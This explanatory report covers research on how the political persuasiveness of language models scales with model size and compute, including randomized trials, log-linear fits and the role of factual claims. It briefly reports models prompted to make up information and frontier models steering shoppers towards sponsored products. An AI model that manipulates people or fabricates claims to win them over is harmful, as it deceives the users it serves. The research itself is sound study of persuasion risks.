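# How the persuasiveness of language models changes with size and compute

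## What does it mean to say that persuasiveness scales with model size?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Many researchers and officials fear that these programs could sway political opinion, and that they will sway it more as companies build bigger ones. Saying that persuasiveness scales with model size means that, of two models that differ only in size, the larger one changes people's opinions more, and that the gain follows a regular curve. Several large experiments have tested this claim since 2024, and most have found gains that shrink as models grow. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that a steep curve would favour whoever controls the largest models.

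### What counts as size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, ties the word "large" to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The smallest model in the persuasion experiments has 70 million parameters, and the largest with a published count has 405 billion. Training sets the parameters' values by having the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. A model can therefore be large because it has many parameters or because it was trained on many tokens.

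Effective compute combines the two. It is the estimated number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training, and the usual approximation comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, notes that the approximation may fail for models built for very long documents,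 because it leaves out computation that grows with the length of text a model handles at once. When developers publish neither the parameter count nor the token count, outsiders have to estimate them.

Models can rank differently by parameter count than by training compute. Qwen1.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Meta's Llama 3 70B have nearly equal parameter counts, but the Llama model was trained on 15 trillion tokens rather than 3 trillion, which took almost five times the compute. This difference affects model quality. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers get the most from a fixed compute budget when they double the tokens every time they double the parameters. Their 70-billion-parameter model outperformed one four times its size that was trained with the same compute on less text.

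Language models are trained in two stages. The first is pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens. Effective compute refers only to this stage. A pre-trained model has learned a great deal about language but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training uses example conversations and human preferences to turn it into an assistant. This second stage can change how well a model argues without changing its size, and companies do it in different ways and mostly don't publish the details, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

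Researchers use two methods to limit differences between models other than size. The first is to compare models within a family, which removes many of these differences. A family is a single design that a developer releases in several sizes, usually with the same or similar training text, as Meta did with Llama 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The second is to take pre-trained models and give them all identical post-training. This report calls the resulting models chat-tuned, and calls models as released by their developers developer post-trained.

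### How an experiment measures persuasion

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized controlled trial with 25,982 American adults recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to one of ten policy issues, such as border restrictions or the electoral college, and then to one of three groups. Three quarters of participants read a message from one of 24 language models, 5% read a message written by a human, and the remaining 20%, the control group, read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

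The persuasive effect is the average answer in the group that read a model's message minus the average in the control group. If the control group averages 50 and the readers average 55, the effect is 5 percentage points (pp). Random assignment lets us attribute this difference to the message because, with enough people, the message is the only systematic difference between the groups. An effect of 5 pp could come from everyone moving five points or from one person in ten moving fifty, so it does not mean that 5% of people changed their minds.

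Any such estimate has some error, because a different sample of participants would have given a somewhat different average. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The design above gave each of the fourteen smallest models only about 350 readers. If their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a plausible figure chosen for illustration, the interval for one such model extends about 3 pp to either side of the estimate. That is too wide to reliably detect a gap of 1 or 2 pp between two models, so the analysis fits one line through the effects of all the models instead of comparing them in pairs.

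Researchers also choose what the control group does, so effects measured against different controls are not strictly comparable. Some experiments give the control group nothing to read or discuss. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic, which separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of talking to a machine.

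Effects from different formats are not directly comparable either. A static message is a single text, here 150 to 250 words, that the participant reads without replying. In a conversation, the model can answer objections. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* exchanged between 2 and 10 turns with a model, for nine minutes on average. They shifted further than people who read a 200-word message from the same model, by 2.9 pp with GPT-4o and 3.6 pp with GPT-4.5, both OpenAI models. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, in smaller studies. Either way, a slope measured in one format should not be used as an estimate of the slope in the other.

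### What a scaling law is

The phrase "scales with model size" comes from work on loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token in real text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls along a power law, meaning that multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. When data and training time are ample, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N cuts the loss by about 5% and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

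Lower prediction error does not guarantee better performance on any given task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 standard language tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse as prediction error fell. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also found that performance improves steadily on some tasks, plateaus on some and degrades on others.

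Persuasion is further from prediction error than any of those tasks. It has no answer key like a quiz does, and its effect depends on readers' own opinions and limits. The original scaling laws therefore don't settle whether persuasion follows a regular curve, which has to be tested by experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) first published their message experiment as *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. The journal version dropped the word "law" from the title and compared the logarithmic curve with four alternatives.

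### The log-linear formula

The curve that researchers fit most often is

effect = a + b × log₁₀(size)

where size is either parameters or compute, b is the slope, and a sets the height of the line. The logarithm to base 10 counts factors of ten, so b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds.

Suppose an invented model with 10 billion parameters has an effect of 5 pp, and b, the gain from a tenfold increase in size, is 1.5 pp. The effect is then 6.5 pp at 100 billion parameters and 8 pp at a trillion. A doubling adds 1.5 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.45 pp. These returns are log-linear, meaning that the effect follows a straight line when size is on a logarithmic axis. Each extra parameter adds less than the one before. The first 1.5 pp takes 90 billion extra parameters, and the next 1.5 pp takes 900 billion. A factor of ten is a natural unit here because training compute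 has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, according to Kearns, who uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Published slopes come in different units. The message experiment uses the natural logarithm, where one unit is about a 2.72-fold increase, and the conversation experiments use the base-10 logarithm. Multiplying a natural-log slope by 0.693 gives the gain per doubling, and multiplying it by 2.303 gives the gain per tenfold increase.

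| Slope | Measure of size | Per natural-log unit | Per doubling | Per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | parameters | 0.65 pp | 0.45 pp | 1.50 pp |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, static messages | parameters | 1.26 pp | 0.87 pp | 2.90 pp |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | effective compute | 0.69 pp | 0.48 pp | 1.59 pp |

The slope for messages in the last column is per tenfold increase in parameters, while the slope for conversations is per tenfold increase in compute, so the column doesn't show that messages gain nearly twice as much from size as conversations do. If a developer increases training tokens in proportion to parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, ten times the compute allows only about 3.2 times the parameters, and 2.90 pp per tenfold in parameters becomes about 1.45 pp per tenfold in compute. If all the models in a family are trained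 on the same number of tokens, compute grows in proportion to parameters and the slope needs no correction. Real sets of models fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Three curves that can look alike

"Diminishing returns" is a loose description, and it fits curves with very different futures. The table gives three invented ones, with effects in pp.

| Parameters | 0.1 billion | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
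|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Saturating | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The log-linear curve keeps rising slowly as models grow. It must break down eventually, since nobody can answer above 100, but with a control group at 50 and a gain of 1.5 pp per tenfold increase in size, that limit is about thirty orders of magnitude away. The saturating curve approaches a ceiling, in this case 8 pp, but never exceeds it. On the threshold curve, a model persuades nobody until it can write a competent argument, and further size adds nothing after that.

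Up to 100 billion parameters, the log-linear and saturating curves differ by at most about 0.1 pp, too little for any affordable experiment to detect. At a trillion parameters, they differ by 0.8 pp. The message experiment had about 2,400 readers for each of its two largest models. With that many readers and the same assumed spread of answers as before, the interval around each effect would still extend about 1.5 pp to either side, which is more than the 0.8 pp gap.

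A threshold can also look like a steady increase with model size. A straight line fitted to the threshold curve at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters rises by 2.4 pp per tenfold increase in size. Extended to 10 trillion parameters, the line predicts an effect of 11.4 pp, but the true effect is still 6 pp. The apparent slope comes entirely from small models that could not do the task. Testing only models above 10 billion parameters would reveal the plateau, but it would take many readers, because a gentle rise is hard to distinguish from no rise over so short a range.

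The same problem arose when Hackenburg and colleagues fitted five curves to their message data. Four of the curves were about equally good at predicting the opinions of people who had read messages from a model left out of the fit, with average errors between 1.39 and 1.51 percentage points (pp), but their forecasts for much larger models differed widely. The best-fitting curve, which has a ceiling, predicted that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be 1.25 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while a power law allowed a gain of perhaps 5 pp.

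Even precise measurements can leave extrapolation uncertain. Measuring a model's prediction error requires no human participants and involves far less noise than measuring persuasiveness, yet *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found that scaling curves can fit the same training runs almost equally well and then diverge. The paper extended curves fitted to four sets of real runs to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Among curves that fit at least as well as the standard method's choice, estimates of the compute needed to reach the same prediction error differed by factors of 14 to 146. A survey by Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a fitted curve stays accurate.

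## How much more persuasive are single messages from larger models?

The main measurement for static messages is still the experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in April and May 2024. They found that a message from a typical model moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards the side it argued for, and that each doubling of a model's parameters added about 0.87 points. They described these gains as "sharply diminishing returns". The slope is robust to checks, but their description understates it.

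### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

The team chose 22 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. They range from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, about a thousandfold difference. The team added two closed models that were then at the frontier, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

The team post-trained the pre-trained versions of all 22 open models on the same 10,000 instructions with good answers, drawn from a public dataset called GPT-4 Alpaca. This training did not teach persuasion specifically. To test whether the choice of dataset mattered, the team ran a pilot with 2,325 participants, comparing versions of Llama-2-7B post-trained on three different public datasets with Meta's own assistant version. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, but the pilot had at most about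 580 readers per version and could easily have missed a difference of 3 pp.

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were available only as finished products, so they could not go through this procedure. The two largest models in the sample therefore differ from the others in post-training as well as size.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, for a total of 720 messages. Three slightly different prompts simply asked for a persuasive argument. Every model argued the same side of each issue. For example, they argued for abolishing the electoral college, for requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and against cutting foreign aid. As a benchmark, the team used ten human-written messages, one per issue, that had persuaded people in an earlier experiment.

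The team followed a preregistered analysis plan. They estimated each message's persuasive effect, adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge, then fitted a line relating the 720 effects to the natural logarithm of the model's parameter count. They used a random-effects meta-analysis, which gives noisy estimates less weight and allows effects to vary across messages, models and issues for reasons unrelated to size.

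### How steep the line is

Persuasiveness rose by an estimated 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters (1.26 pp per natural-log unit), with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.3 pp. The interval excludes zero, so larger models did write more persuasive messages, but the true slope could be about 50% shallower or steeper than the estimate.

The height of the line is less certain than its slope. Hackenburg and colleagues give 5.77 pp as the effect for a model of average size, which they put at 37.9 billion parameters. That figure is the ordinary average of the 24 parameter counts, and two closed models, which the team assumed to have 300 billion parameters each, raise it considerably. But the line is fitted to the logarithm of size, and the average logarithm corresponds to a model of only about 6 billion parameters. Predictions at any given size differ by 2.3 pp depending on which of these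 two averages the 5.77 pp belongs to. If it belongs to 37.9 billion, the line predicts that messages from the smallest model push readers 2 pp in the wrong direction, which makes 6 billion more plausible. The predicted gain from one size to another is the same either way, so differences are safer to use than predicted levels.

The team also measured size by the number of pre-training tokens, which predicted persuasiveness far less well than the parameter count did. This does not show that training longer is useless, because model families differ in many ways besides tokens, and models within a family often share the same training text.

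Size also explains only a modest part of why some messages are more persuasive than others. After adjusting for size and issue, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 pp, more than the 2.9 pp gained from a tenfold increase in parameters. Models of the same size differed less, with a standard deviation of about 1 pp. Testing several messages from one model and keeping the best might gain as much as switching to a model ten times larger.

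### Are frontier models "barely" better?

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that frontier models were "barely more persuasive" than models at least an order of magnitude smaller. They changed this to "only slightly" in the abstract of the 2025 *PNAS* article but kept "barely" in the body. Neither phrase fits the slope very well, because a gain of 2.9 pp per tenfold increase is half of the average effect of 5.77 pp, and a campaign would care about an improvement of that size.

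The team's main support for the phrase is direct comparisons between models. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B were about as persuasive as the two closed models, and neither closed model was more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B by a statistically significant margin. But a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equal, particularly when one had few readers. About 350 people read a message from Qwen1.5-7B, compared with about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the illustrative figure used earlier, the gap must be close to 5 pp for a comparison of this size to have a four in five chance of detecting it. The fitted line puts the gap between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 300-billion-parameter model at 4.7 pp, so the comparison could easily have come out non-significant even if the line were exactly right.

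The result for Llama-2-13B is more informative because that model had about 800 readers, enough to detect a 3.4 pp gap 80% of the time. The line predicts a gap of 4.0 pp, so there is some sign that the largest models fell short of it. But these two models were picked from the 20 with 40 billion parameters or fewer, and with estimates this noisy, a few small models will come out near the top by luck.

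None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written texts. The team chose those texts because they had worked before, which makes them hard to beat, but there are only ten of them, so the comparison is imprecise.

Whether returns to model size diminish "sharply" depends on how one draws the graph. Hackenburg and colleagues plot the same line twice, and it flattens when the horizontal axis shows the raw number of parameters but stays straight when the axis is logarithmic. The logarithmic version is the better guide to what developers gain, because they make models larger by multiplying their size. The preprint also put a ceiling on persuasiveness at about 12 percentage points, although its main log-linear curve has no ceiling.

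### Does the line bend?

A real ceiling would make the line bend downwards even on a logarithmic axis, and the team tested for this in two ways. They first added quadratic and cubic terms, which allow the line to curve, but neither significantly improved the prediction. As with the comparisons between models, the data are noisy, so this test could have missed a gentle bend.

The comparison with four other curves did show signs of flattening, but the team had not planned that analysis in advance. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling. AIC and BIC both measure how closely a curve fits the data, with a penalty for each extra adjustable number. Lower scores are better, and BIC's penalty is larger. The log-logistic curve beat the log-linear one by 9.4 points on AIC, a substantial margin by the usual rules of thumb, but by only 1.5 points on BIC, which is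 negligible. Both scores were also calculated as if the roughly 19,500 readers were independent observations. But they read just 720 messages between them, and people who read the same message were all affected by whatever was good or bad about it. The scores therefore probably overstate how clearly the data favour any one curve.

The evidence for flattening also depends on the assumed sizes of the two closed models. Neither company has published a parameter count, and the team's figure of 300 billion is a deliberately low guess. (One sentence in the journal article describes the models as *under* 300 billion, which looks like a misprint, since the preprint has *over*.) Unconfirmed reports put them at around 1.7 trillion. If those reports are right, the two models belong further to the right on the graph at the same height, and the curve has to flatten more to reach them. Repeating the comparison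 with 1.7 trillion strengthened the evidence for a flattening curve, with AIC gaps of 15 to 25 points. The basic finding, that persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of size, held for assumed sizes up to and beyond a trillion.

For the open models, the slope remained when the analysis allowed each family its own average level of persuasiveness. This check was needed because the families with the largest models might also have had better training text. The slope also remained without Pythia-70M, the smallest model. Its messages were often incoherent, and readers were much more likely to guess that an AI had written them.

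Beyond the range of the experiment, the preregistered line predicts much larger gains than the log-logistic curve does. Going from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would add 2.9 pp according to the line and less than 1 pp according to the curve. At 30 trillion, the line predicts a gain of 5.8 pp over 300 billion. The team's main analysis therefore implies gains at least as large as the power law does, although they present the power law as the contrasting, more worrying case. Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, publicised the study with the flatter forecast and announced that research "may be hitting the ceiling", a claim the data are consistent with but do not establish.

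### Some issues reward size more than others

The effect of model size varied considerably between issues. Across the ten issues, the slope averaged 1.26 pp per natural-log unit, with a standard deviation of 0.87. If slopes follow a bell curve, about two thirds of similar issues would show gains between 0.9 and 4.9 pp for a tenfold increase in size, and about 7% would show no gain or a loss. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues give two examples. Messages on affirmative action had small effects, and larger models added little. Messages on privatising veterans' healthcare had much larger effects, which rose more steeply with model size.

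People may hold less firm opinions about veterans' healthcare, so that every message moves them further and the gain from model size grows in proportion. The team raise this possibility but leave it open, and their estimates support it only weakly. The correlation between an issue's average effect and its slope was 0.35, but the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86, as wide as one would expect from ten issues.

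The choice of issues probably made the effects larger. The team took them from an earlier study, choosing issues on which messages had measurably shifted opinion and neither party's supporters were already near the end of the scale. Such issues are useful for comparing models, because differences between models can't be detected if nobody's opinion changes. On more entrenched questions, such as which party to vote for, both the effects and the gains from model size could be smaller.

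### Limits of the experiment

Each model contributed only three messages per issue, 30 in total, which is a small sample of what it can write. Each message from the fourteen smallest models had only about a dozen readers. The slope is much more reliable than any single model's effect because it pools all the models, but the ranking of individual models is not very reliable.

The participants were also more liberal, more Democratic and more female than the country as a whole. The team argue that this would at most inflate all the effects equally, without changing the shape of the curve. That is true if receptive people move a fixed number of points further whichever message they read. If they move, say, 20% further, the slope is also inflated by 20%, although the returns would still follow the same kind of curve.

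OpenAI and Anthropic might also have trained their models to be less persuasive, which would make the gains from size look smaller than they are. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this unlikely, because such training would probably make the models worse at creative writing and argument in general, and because both models wrote every political message they were asked for. But the models could still have milder habits, such as hedging a one-sided case.

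The frontier models in the study, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo, are now several generations old, so its results no longer show how persuasive the best current models are. The study is still useful for estimating how persuasiveness changes with model size, because few others have given so many models the same post-training and then tested them on people.

### Later evidence and other fields

More recent conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a static 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved British participants by about 7 percentage points in both cases. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as its largest model at the time, yet its messages seem to have been no more persuasive than GPT-4o's. This fits the idea of a ceiling on how persuasive short texts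 can be, but the models' post-training also differed and is undisclosed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of other changes.

Other studies also find that larger models tend to persuade better, though they don't measure a curve. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey later extended to work published up to October 2025, describes several. In one, Llama-2-70B-chat wrote more persuasive justifications than the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions. In another, ChatGPT's political messages tailored to the reader were more persuasive than those of its predecessor, GPT-3. The survey interprets the static-message experiment as showing that gains become modest "beyond a certain threshold", but the log-linear line has no threshold, and the evidence for flattening comes from the unplanned comparison of curves.

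In marketing, the clearest comparison of sizes comes from researchers at Adobe, a software company. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, collected pairs of similar tweets that the same company account had posted within 45 days of each other and that had drawn very different numbers of likes. They asked models to rewrite the less popular tweet, and an AI judge compared the results. The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Vicuna-1.5-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 877, which is below the 979 of the unpopular tweets it was supposed to improve. Llama 3 70B scored 1,187 and GPT-4 scored 1,213. (The text of the paper ranks Llama 3 70B above GPT-4, which its own scores contradict.)

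The direction of the effect matches the political experiment, but size was not the strongest influence. After Singh and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on their tweet data, it scored 1,299 and overtook GPT-4. However, the judge was another 13-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on the same kind of data, including the test set, so it may have favoured rewrites from a model with similar training. Likes are also a better measure of attention than of persuasion.

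Studies that find no difference between models are weak evidence about the effect of size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the type of model did not significantly predict the effect on its own. But the analysis grouped models by name, which put GPT-4 in the same category as GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five frontier models steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and no two differed significantly. All five were near the top of the size range, where the log-linear line predicts small differences. The groups were also small. In one condition, 80 people talked to GPT-5.2, and the interval for the share who chose a sponsored product was 18.7% to 38.8%.

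## Why do larger models persuade better?

Forecasts of persuasiveness depend on why larger models persuade better. If small models persuade poorly because they write garbled or off-topic text, size should stop helping once a model writes competently. If large models persuade better because they use more facts, the gains could last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues have proposed both explanations, competence for static messages and facts for conversations. Competence probably explains much of the gain among the smallest models, though the analysis supporting this explanation is weak. The evidence that facts persuade is better, but most of it comes from changing a model's instructions, not its size.

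### Competence and the task-completion score

In their preprint on static messages, Hackenburg and colleagues conceded that a flattening curve is hard to read as a ceiling without knowing why it rises in the first place. Larger models might use more emotional language, for example, or write longer and more detailed messages, and future models might do more of the same. The team therefore measured six features of the messages:

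- length in words
- vocabulary, as the number of different words divided by the total
- readability, from a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences
- the share of moral words
- the share of emotional words
- task completion

Task completion is a score from 0 to 3. A message earns one point if its spelling, punctuation and grammar are mostly correct, one if it is mostly about the assigned issue, and one if it mostly argues for the assigned side. These criteria are easy to meet, so even a dull essay can score 3.

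Two of the researchers independently rated 200 messages on all three criteria. They agreed on 581 of the 600 judgements, and a third researcher settled the rest. GPT-4 then rated the same messages and matched the human verdicts 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the whole set. Its agreement with the researchers was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the right side.

Task completion was the only one of the six features that significantly predicted persuasiveness. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, while those scoring between 2.5 and 3 had substantial effects. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus got the maximum score. After adding the score to the main analysis, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of task completion remained.

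This is the basis for the claim of an "imminent ceiling". If larger models persuade better only because they are more competent, and the best models are already fully competent by this measure, then making them larger should not make them more persuasive. According to the preprint's abstract, task completion "appears to account for larger models' persuasive advantage". In the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues say only that it may do so, and they make the conclusion conditional on this.

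The comparison of features also could not test some other possible explanations. All the prompts asked for about 200 words, so length had little room to vary and the experiment could not show whether larger models would persuade better by writing more. The six features did not include the number of facts in a message, which later became the team's main explanation for persuasion in conversation.

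### Why the mediation analysis is weak

The technique the team used is called mediation analysis. It asks whether one thing affects another by way of a third, the mediator. Here the question is whether size raises persuasiveness by way of task completion. The usual method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much persuasiveness rises with size. In this experiment the answer is 1.26 pp per natural-log unit of parameters.
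2. Check that the mediator also rises with size, since otherwise it can't carry the effect.
3. Estimate the effect of size again, this time comparing models with the same value of the mediator. Whatever remains is the part of the effect that does not pass through the mediator.

As an invented example, suppose that each natural-log unit of size raises the task-completion score by 0.15 points, and that each point adds 8 pp of persuasion. Task completion then accounts for 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 pp of the 1.26 pp gained per unit of size, leaving 0.06 pp for everything else. The team's actual result is similar, with task completion accounting for most of the gain.

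Step 3 gives a causal answer only if nothing else affects both the mediator (task completion) and the outcome (persuasiveness). Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned readers to messages but could not randomly assign sizes or task-completion scores to models. Models that stay on topic probably also know more about the issue and reason better about it. If their knowledge is what persuades people, rather than their staying on topic, task-completion scores will still predict persuasiveness, and adjusting for them will still shrink the effect of size. The team raise this possibility and say that the inference "should be held lightly".

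Size and task completion also rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. Including both in the analysis makes the estimate for each less precise. The effect of size could therefore still be well above zero even if it is no longer significant.

The team did not preregister the features, scoring rules or adjustment for this part of the study, so the analysis is better suited to suggesting an explanation than to confirming one.

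The most serious weakness is that the score has a maximum. A barely adequate message and a brilliant one both get 3, so the score can't distinguish between good models. Frontier models' perfect scores show that they can do the task, but not that they do it as well as possible. The survey by Noels and colleagues describes a study in which researchers told models to make their language more or less persuasive, and a 7-billion-parameter model adjusted its language less than larger models did. All of these models might score 3 for a single message and still differ in how well they follow such instructions.

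Competence is a good explanation for why the smallest models are less persuasive. Some of their messages were incoherent and others argued for the wrong side, and such messages are unlikely to persuade people. But competence doesn't help much in predicting whether a model with a trillion parameters would be more persuasive than one with 100 billion.

### Facts and information density

The explanation based on facts comes from conversation experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*. They used GPT-4o to identify the fact-checkable claims that the models made in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the models' messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of claims in a conversation its information density, although it is a total and not a rate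 per word.

They also randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or giving lots of facts and evidence. The facts-and-evidence prompt worked best, with an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. The prompts to appeal to moral values and to use "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the user's own views, did worse than the basic prompt.

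Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more, by 0.30 percentage points per additional claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77 (0.76 in the preprint), but its interval of 0.09 to 0.99 means the relationship could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect.

The team also estimated how much of the variation in persuasiveness the number of claims could explain. They predicted the average number of claims for each combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation, then tested how well those predictions explained people's opinions after the conversation, compared with the best prediction from the combinations themselves. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation overall and 75% among developer post-trained models. These figures include differences between models, and a model that makes more claims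 may also be better in other ways, so they don't measure how much of the persuasion the claims caused.

Random assignment makes this evidence stronger than the evidence for task completion, because differences between prompts can't come from differences between models. But the team randomised the prompts, not the claims, and a prompt can change a conversation in many ways at once. In the third study, the prompt that told models to show that other people agree with the position produced about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 for the basic prompt. At 0.30 pp per claim, it should have been over 2 pp more persuasive than the basic prompt, but it was 0.9 pp less persuasive. The debate prompt produced nearly 13 claims and was 1.2 pp more persuasive than the basic prompt, so what the claims are about evidently matters too.

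Each additional claim also seems to add less persuasion. The table compares the information prompt with the basic prompt in each round of conversations, and the last column shows the extra persuasion per extra claim.

| Round | Models | Claims, basic prompt | Claims, information prompt | Extra persuasion | Per extra claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first conversation | 13 models of many sizes | 2.4 | 8.9 | 1.41 pp | 0.22 pp |
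| Study 1, second conversation | GPT-4o | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.65 pp | 0.41 pp |
| Study 2 | open and closed models | 3.4 | 9.1 | 2.05 pp | 0.36 pp |
| Study 3 | frontier models only | 4.3 | 21.8 | 2.81 pp | 0.16 pp |

The frontier models in study 3 added about 17 claims and gained little more persuasiveness than GPT-4o did from adding 6. The comparison is rough because the models differed, but it suggests that each additional claim adds less persuasiveness than the ones before it.

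Larger chat-tuned models made more accurate claims, but accuracy does not seem to be what made them more persuasive. Fine-tuning Llama models on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but barely changed persuasion (+0.26 points, not significant). Telling the largest Llama model to make up information did not significantly change its persuasiveness either.

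### Do larger models make more claims?

Facts can explain the effect of size only if larger models make more claims *because* they are larger. That seems plausible, since a larger model stores more knowledge and may recall it more easily. But the slope of 0.30 pp comes from comparing prompts, and no equivalent experiment varies the number of claims between small and large models.

Some evidence points to post-training instead. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, that outsiders believe to be the same size. Prompting the models to use information increased the number of claims far more in the later version, to over 25 per conversation. The later version was also more persuasive. A model can therefore make many more claims without being larger.

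The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the effect of post-training. In study 2, the team used a second model to choose the most persuasive of several candidate replies from the Llama models. This added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 pp of persuasion. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 pp, roughly a seventh of the gain. The chosen replies must have been more persuasive for other reasons too, such as which claims they made or how well they answered the user.

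A comparison in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that newer models make more claims. The researchers reused a persuasion prompt and 60 issues from the *Science* experiments, and their chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier work. They think the newer model is the most obvious reason but note that they did not run a controlled comparison. The older figure is also an average over many models and all eight prompts, some of which led models away from factual argument. The comparison is also limited as evidence about size, because newer models are not necessarily larger.

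### What the 2026 studies add

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the best recent evidence on the role of facts. In the study, frontier models and people, including champion debaters, tried to persuade the same pool of participants. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, and the fit was just as good among the human groups alone. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so the AI's advantage doesn't come only from writing more. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the gap between AI and humans was no longer significant. This mediation analysis has the same weaknesses as the one for task completion, but the pattern holds for both people and machines.

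The number of claims doesn't explain every result in that study. When the researchers slowed and shortened the AI's replies, it made about 12 claims per conversation but was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it and averaged fewer than five. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average.

Persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much persuasion as going from 10 to 20. This fits the diminishing returns in the table above. If the number of claims a model makes grew by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size, persuasion would rise by a constant number of points, producing the log-linear curve. Nobody has established that claims grow this way, but if they do, increasing size would keep adding persuasion even after models are competent.

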